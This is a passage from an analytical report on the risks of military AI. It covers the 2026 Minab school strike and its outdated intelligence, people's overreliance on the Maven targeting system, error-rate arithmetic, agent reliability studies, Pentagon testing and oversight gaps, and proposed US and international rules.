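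Counts of the dead differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two counts, 156 dead including 120 schoolchildren from the Minab prosecutor, and 157 dead including 123 children from independent investigators. Livingstone attributes a figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), and Egypt Independent quotes Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults. The first two counts are probably the most accurate because they nearly agree and are more detailed.

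As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that investigators submitted the findings to Central Command in April and that members of Congress demanded their release in July. Most of what outsiders know about the inside of the process therefore comes from anonymous officials. Torpey summarises the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation from September that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review.

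The error began in US databases, which had listed the compound as a military site for years. A person familiar with the preliminary findings, quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, said Central Command took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Yet a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the notes.

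Staff then entered the site into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence with tools for choosing targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI, and that some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the officials are right, these users made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound.

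CNN's sources described a different fault, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Both accounts could be true, because the alerts may have been in different software from Maven or may have shown only that a record was old, not that a school now stood there. A new warning would help prevent another such strike if users had been waiting for one, but not if officers had been ignoring the warnings they had.

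Over recent years the Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. One person checking 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping would have less than a minute and a half for each. Even the old team of ten would have had only about 14 minutes per target, so it would have needed to start before the war or concentrate on the riskiest sites, such as those near homes and schools.

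How far AI is to blame is still in dispute. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and notes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites already on file. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows that its software failed. Since the strike, the company has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The new features suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't prove that the earlier version was defective, since software can work as designed and still lack a check that its users assume it has.

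No public evidence shows that a foundation model played any part in the Minab strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested targets on the first day, but not that it suggested this one, and the site had been in the databases long before anybody added a language model to Maven. The strike is therefore evidence about how people review a fast system, but it doesn't show how often language models choose the wrong target.

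In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Torpey quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The United States says it does not target civilians, and it has not publicly accepted responsibility.

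### The Vincennes: an error in the other direction

People can make errors like this without modern AI. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed 290 people. O'Connor writes that investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own wrong judgement.

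Before Minab, some staff reportedly trusted a system too much, while the crew of the *Vincennes* trusted theirs too little. Teaching people to distrust software more might therefore have helped at Minab but done harm on the *Vincennes*. The planners needed to know that Maven would not detect an old record, and the crew needed a reason to believe their system's identification at that moment.

The two cases also differ in how much time people had to check the target. The crew believed that an enemy aircraft was approaching and that they could lose their ship if they waited. The building in Minab could not move or attack anyone, and the evidence that it was a school had been available for years. Commanders may have wanted to hit the whole base in the opening hours to preserve surprise, but they could still have checked the site beforehand.

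### Slower decisions or better checks afterwards?

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. A force that doesn't check results can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

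Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that speed weakens human control because operators have very little time to review the intelligence, so mistakes will follow. He added that because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, one design flaw can cause problems on a large scale. He also argues that leaders have confused the number of targets they hit with progress towards winning the war.

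Lewis is right that a person's approval is weak evidence of accuracy, and his remedy would provide the numbers missing from the public record. A force wouldn't have to investigate every strike. If it investigated 300 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran, chosen at random, it would expect to find about six errors at a 2% error rate and about 30 at a 10% rate, which is easily enough to distinguish the two rates. But checks after a strike can't help the people killed by the first mistake, and they work poorly when strikes come quickly. If investigators need three days to establish what a strike hit, a force striking 340 targets a day will strike about 1,000 more before it learns of the fault. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but the opening wave of strikes was already under way.

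Feldstein's argument is strongest when there is no time to consult a second source. It applies less to fixed sites, which reviewers can check before a war starts. A commander could require a recent image and a check against public maps for every building on the list, while allowing faster decisions on a launcher that is about to fire. IAPS goes further and proposes that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, with a named person accountable for each engagement. If the review took 20 minutes at each of three stages, the 20 hypothetical teams could handle 480 targets a day. A force that wanted to strike 1,000 would have to add reviewers, start reviewing earlier or strike fewer targets.

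## Is the risk in operations likely to rise or fall?

The number of AI errors that take effect in military operations will probably rise over the next few years, even though individual recommendations are likely to become more reliable. Official figures show that armed forces are using AI far more often, and there is little sign that they are getting better at catching its mistakes. The evidence on reliability and error-catching is weaker, because no armed force has published its AI error rates or the share of errors its reviewers catch.

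### Fewer mistakes per use, but more in total

Suppose a headquarters has an older tool that makes 1,000 recommendations a month and is wrong 5% of the time. Reviewers catch 80% of the 50 errors, so 10 take effect. A newer tool makes 20,000 recommendations a month and is wrong 1% of the time. Reviewers have less time for each recommendation and catch 60% of the 200 errors, so 80 take effect.

Uncaught errors have risen eightfold, even though each recommendation is a fifth as likely to be wrong. There are 20 times as many recommendations, and 40% of errors now get through instead of 20%, so the total has grown by a factor of 20 × 1/5 × 2 = 8. The table shows what would bring it back to 10.

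| Change to the newer tool | Uncaught errors a month |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Staff use it 2,500 times a month | 10 |
| Its error rate falls to 0.125% | 10 |
| Reviewers catch 95% of its errors | 10 |
| 10,000 uses, 0.5% errors, 80% caught | 10 |

The comparison also depends on what people would have done without the newer tool. Uncaught errors make up 0.4% of its recommendations, compared with 1% of the older tool's. If staff would otherwise have made the other 19,000 decisions themselves, with 1% of them wrong and unnoticed, there would have been 200 errors in total, and the newer tool would have cut that to 80. But if nobody would otherwise have made those decisions, the newer tool would have raised the total from 10 to 80. When staff use chatbots to fill in travel forms, they are doing work they already had to do. But an official described to Manson a rise in daily targeting capacity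 from under 100 to 5,000, which would be mostly new work if a force ever used it.

Severity can matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose each of the older tool's 10 uncaught errors does one unit of harm. If the newer tool does only office work, and each of its errors does a tenth of a unit, its 80 errors do 8 units in total, less than the older tool's 10. But if four of the 80 lead to strikes on the wrong building, at 100 units each, the total is about 408 units, 98% of it from those four errors. A force that only counted errors would record 80 in both cases and miss the difference in harm.

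Rare failures that cause many errors at once also raise the average. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a faulty update lets through 5,000 extra errors at once. That adds an average of 50 errors a month, raising the total from 80 to 130, although nearly every month would still have about 80. There is a 55% chance that no such failure would happen in five years, so a commander could easily take a lucky run as evidence that the system is safe.

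### The likely direction of each factor

| Factor | Likely direction | Main basis for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses (N) | Up sharply | Data on users and strikes |
| Failure rate (p) | Down on familiar tasks, unknown on new ones | Data, mostly from civilian tests |
| Share of failures caught (c) | Probably down where the pace rises | Small experiments, audits and argument |
| Harm from each uncaught failure (s) | Up as agents gain more powers | Argument from announced plans |
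| Simultaneous failures | Unclear | Civilian data on shared errors, and argument |

It is unclear whether the risk in the last row will rise or fall. More units now depend on the Maven Smart System, which raises the risk, but the system no longer depends on a single company's language model, which lowers it.

The Pentagon is both permitting and encouraging wider use of AI. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) tells its AI office to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and says future funding will depend mainly on those measures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. A programme manager therefore has a reason to raise N even where the benefit is doubtful. The strategy also calls for measures of how fast the department deploys AI. It doesn't require a count of errors, although a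 good measure of a tool's effect on missions would have to account for them.

The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI as of February, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the real number was probably higher.

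Better tools could lower the risk, such as the one that beat human planners in the Air Force's deliberately difficult DASH-3 experiment. Software could also protect civilians by re-checking the intelligence behind every proposed target, and Palantir added checks of this kind to Maven after the strike on the school in Minab. A gain is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have published figures showing that AI has reduced civilian deaths in any campaign.

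### Does reliability improve as fast as capability?

AI agents complete more tasks than they did two years ago, but they are not much more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two civilian tests. One had 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In the other, the agent handled customer service for a simulated airline and could issue refunds and change bookings.

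Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail at random 20% of the time. They combined the results into a reliability score, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, still works when conditions change, and identifies when it is likely to be wrong. The score deliberately leaves out how often the agent succeeds. Over the two years, it rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the assistant tasks.

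Progress was uneven. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. Most models performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when somebody merely reworded the request. Consistency remained low. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can attempt a task in more ways.

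p may still have fallen, because an agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% makes a quarter as many mistakes, whatever its reliability score. The result for c is more worrying, because reviewers with limited time need to know which answers to check. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer, and is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which to check. The researchers found that calibration had improved noticeably. The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

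In the worked example, a reviewer with time to check one recommendation in five would catch about 20% of the errors if the tool's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy. If the tool always reported less confidence in its errors than in its correct answers, the same reviewer could catch every error by checking the least confident fifth, because only 1% of recommendations are wrong. Better confidence estimates could therefore greatly reduce the risk without making the model more accurate.

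These results are the best evidence on the trend, but they are limited. The airline test had only 26 tasks left after the researchers removed faulty ones, and another AI model judged whether agents had broken the rules. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. GPT-6.2 Astra did well when Google's researchers repeated easy questions, which suggests that consistency may have improved since, though answering questions is different from completing long tasks.

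Reliability also depends heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models probably do better, but the range shows why a force can't apply one test's failure rate to everything a model does. The Department of War's strategy says that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". They are clearly getting smarter, but the Princeton results show them becoming more robust only in some ways.

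### Faster replacement and more autonomy

The Pentagon's aim of deploying new models within 30 days of their release could lower both p and c. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but reviewers don't yet know what its mistakes look like. Suppose reviewers of the newer tool catch 60% of its 200 monthly errors in the first month, 70% in the second and 80% from then on. With the same model all year, 80 + 60 + 10 × 40 = 540 errors get through. If a new model arrives every month and the catch rate returns to 60% each time, 12 × 80 = 960 get through. Monthly replacement lets fewer errors through only if it brings the average error rate down from 1% to below about 0.56%.

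Models can improve that fast, so frequent replacement isn't always a mistake. The reviewers' experience may also partly carry over, especially between versions from the same company.

More autonomy mainly affects c and s. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without a human check. In the Pentagon's AI strategy, Agent Network covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The department says commanders will make every decision. If they do, the main danger is that they will have less time for each one.

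Some weapons can already attack without that check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, may switch between modes in which a person approves the attack and modes in which software carries it out. In the software-controlled modes, c is zero unless another program can stop the attack, so the same weapon's risk can change greatly within hours. They propose that stricter oversight should depend on a system's behaviour rather than on labels such as "fully autonomous". It would apply to any system that needs machine learning to work, has the weaknesses that come with it, and helps to decide on lethal force with some degree of autonomy, even if a person gives the final approval. These criteria would cover much of Maven.

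Competition between states can make all these factors worse. Governments don't know how well their rivals' systems work, so they may overestimate them and invest more to avoid falling behind. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the need for combat experience could even tempt leaders to seek a conflict to test their weapons. They also describe a scenario in which an armed system on a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. These forecasts rest on argument. Military spending on AI has increased, but no known war has started in either of these ways.

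### Can the Pentagon check what it fields?

The US Department of Defense has lost part of its capacity to test weapons while speeding up their delivery. In May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and ended its contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. Staffing later partly recovered.

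The office oversaw 173 weapon programmes in 2025. If every post had been filled by an assessor, each would have had one or two programmes before the cuts and about six at the staffing level Hegseth ordered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes simplified some procedures but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also worried that the armed services would avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons.

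GAO relied largely on what it was told by the staff, who had an obvious interest in the answer. It did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. The office oversees weapon programmes, so its losses probably matter more for AI in drones and missiles than for chatbots on GenAI.mil.

According to GAO's October report, the Pentagon council that coordinates work on "Responsible AI", the department's name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that the council still has no charter and that only three of the programme's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026. Of the 64 pieces of work in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April.

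GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes gives the results:

| Question about the chosen system | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will somebody continuously monitor its outputs in use? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has your office identified its operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any requirements for it match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |

The seven positive answers about monitoring are encouraging, but they describe intentions, and ten systems are too few to represent 378. The survey also ended in August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before the January strategy. A Marine Corps respondent said tools for checking AI were unavailable on classified networks, where the most consequential work takes place. An Air Force respondent said companies did not disclose enough about their models.

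The department agreed to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staffing problem, but officials had also told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, defended that reorganisation, saying that moving the office under the Pentagon's head of research had let it work much more quickly. He may be right, but GAO's findings concern checking, which could fall behind even as the office works faster.

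The Pentagon may also be slow to learn from its AI purchases. In a separate review, GAO reported that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from buying AI, including lessons about testing requirements, because their policies did not require them to.

The January strategy makes these gaps more important. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fielding AI, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry, who want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, think many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago, but complain that it has built nothing to replace them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four main aims, but did not assign the work to any office or fund it. Kane and Chaudhry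 add that rushed testing can slow adoption, because soldiers stop using tools whose failures surprise them.

### What the Senate bill would add

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make large AI contractors tell the Pentagon more about their models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would apply to companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

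Banks presents the bill mainly as protection against spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand says that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reports could reduce the risk of common-mode failure by alerting every unit that uses the same model to a fault that one customer discovers. But seven days is long enough for a campaign that strikes 340 targets a day to strike 2,380.

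The bill focuses on what companies know, while the military has much of the missing information. A developer can report that its model sometimes invents facts, but it usually can't see how often officers act on that false information. The Pentagon would have to measure that itself. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it in October.

### Rules in Britain, NATO and the United Nations

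America's allies put more emphasis on assurance in their published rules. NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, one of which calls for systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. In 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, that requires its organisations to name senior officers responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. Neither text sets a maximum failure rate. The NATO principle is also hard to apply to a general language model, whose main attraction is that staff can use it for tasks nobody defined in advance. These rules would lower risk if commanders followed them closely, but there is no public data on whether British or NATO systems fail less often than American ones.

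A global agreement is further away. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement.

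The decision will therefore have little effect on operational risk before late 2028. Even then, rules for autonomous weapons may not cover software that recommends targets to a person, and armed forces now use most of their targeting AI in this way.

A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare it with a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether a drone's software is able to attack without permission, and its owners could change the software after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for formal arms control. As an alternative, they describe confidence-building measures, in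 which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits. They argue by analogy and want more research because the necessary tools don't exist yet.

### Does delay carry the greater risk?

The Department of War argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research, also believes it has used too little AI in the past. The case for moving fast deserves serious consideration, because the risk formula counts only the harm from a system's failures and leaves out soldiers who die because an enemy with better software found them first. But the department's strategy gives no estimate of either risk to support its conclusion.

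Khlaaf and Myers West reply that unreliable and insecure AI could itself weaken the United States against China, and that an arms race doesn't justify lower safety standards. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Even during the nuclear race with the Soviet Union, he proposed a firm limit on the danger from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that engineers should measure risks and leave elected governments to decide which to accept. This history shows that a country in an arms race can set safety limits, at least for civilian power stations. It is weaker evidence about weapons, which armed forces have often rushed into use when they thought they were losing.

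The two sides disagree partly about how to compare an error with a lost opportunity. The worked example can make this comparison explicit. Suppose the headquarters keeps its older tool for three more months while testers study the newer one, and their findings let reviewers catch 80% of its errors instead of 60%. Over two years, 10 errors a month get through for 3 months and 40 a month for the next 21, a total of 870. If the headquarters adopts the newer tool immediately and the reviewers don't improve, 80 a month get through for 24 months, a total of 1,920. The delay prevents 1,050 errors, but the headquarters receives 57,000 fewer recommendations, or about 54 for each error prevented.

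For travel forms, the delay would not be worthwhile, since 54 completed forms probably matter more than one mistake. If an error can destroy a school, few people would accept it in exchange for 54 more recommended targets, unless those targets were about to kill somebody. The result also changes if reviewers would have learned just as much by using the tool, or if the older tool is much worse than assumed.

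In peacetime, a headquarters loses little by going without 57,000 recommendations, and its testers have time to find the errors before anybody fires a weapon. During a war, the same delay could get people killed. That is a strong reason to do the slow testing before a war starts, but the January strategy tells officials to judge risks "as if we were at war" even when they aren't.
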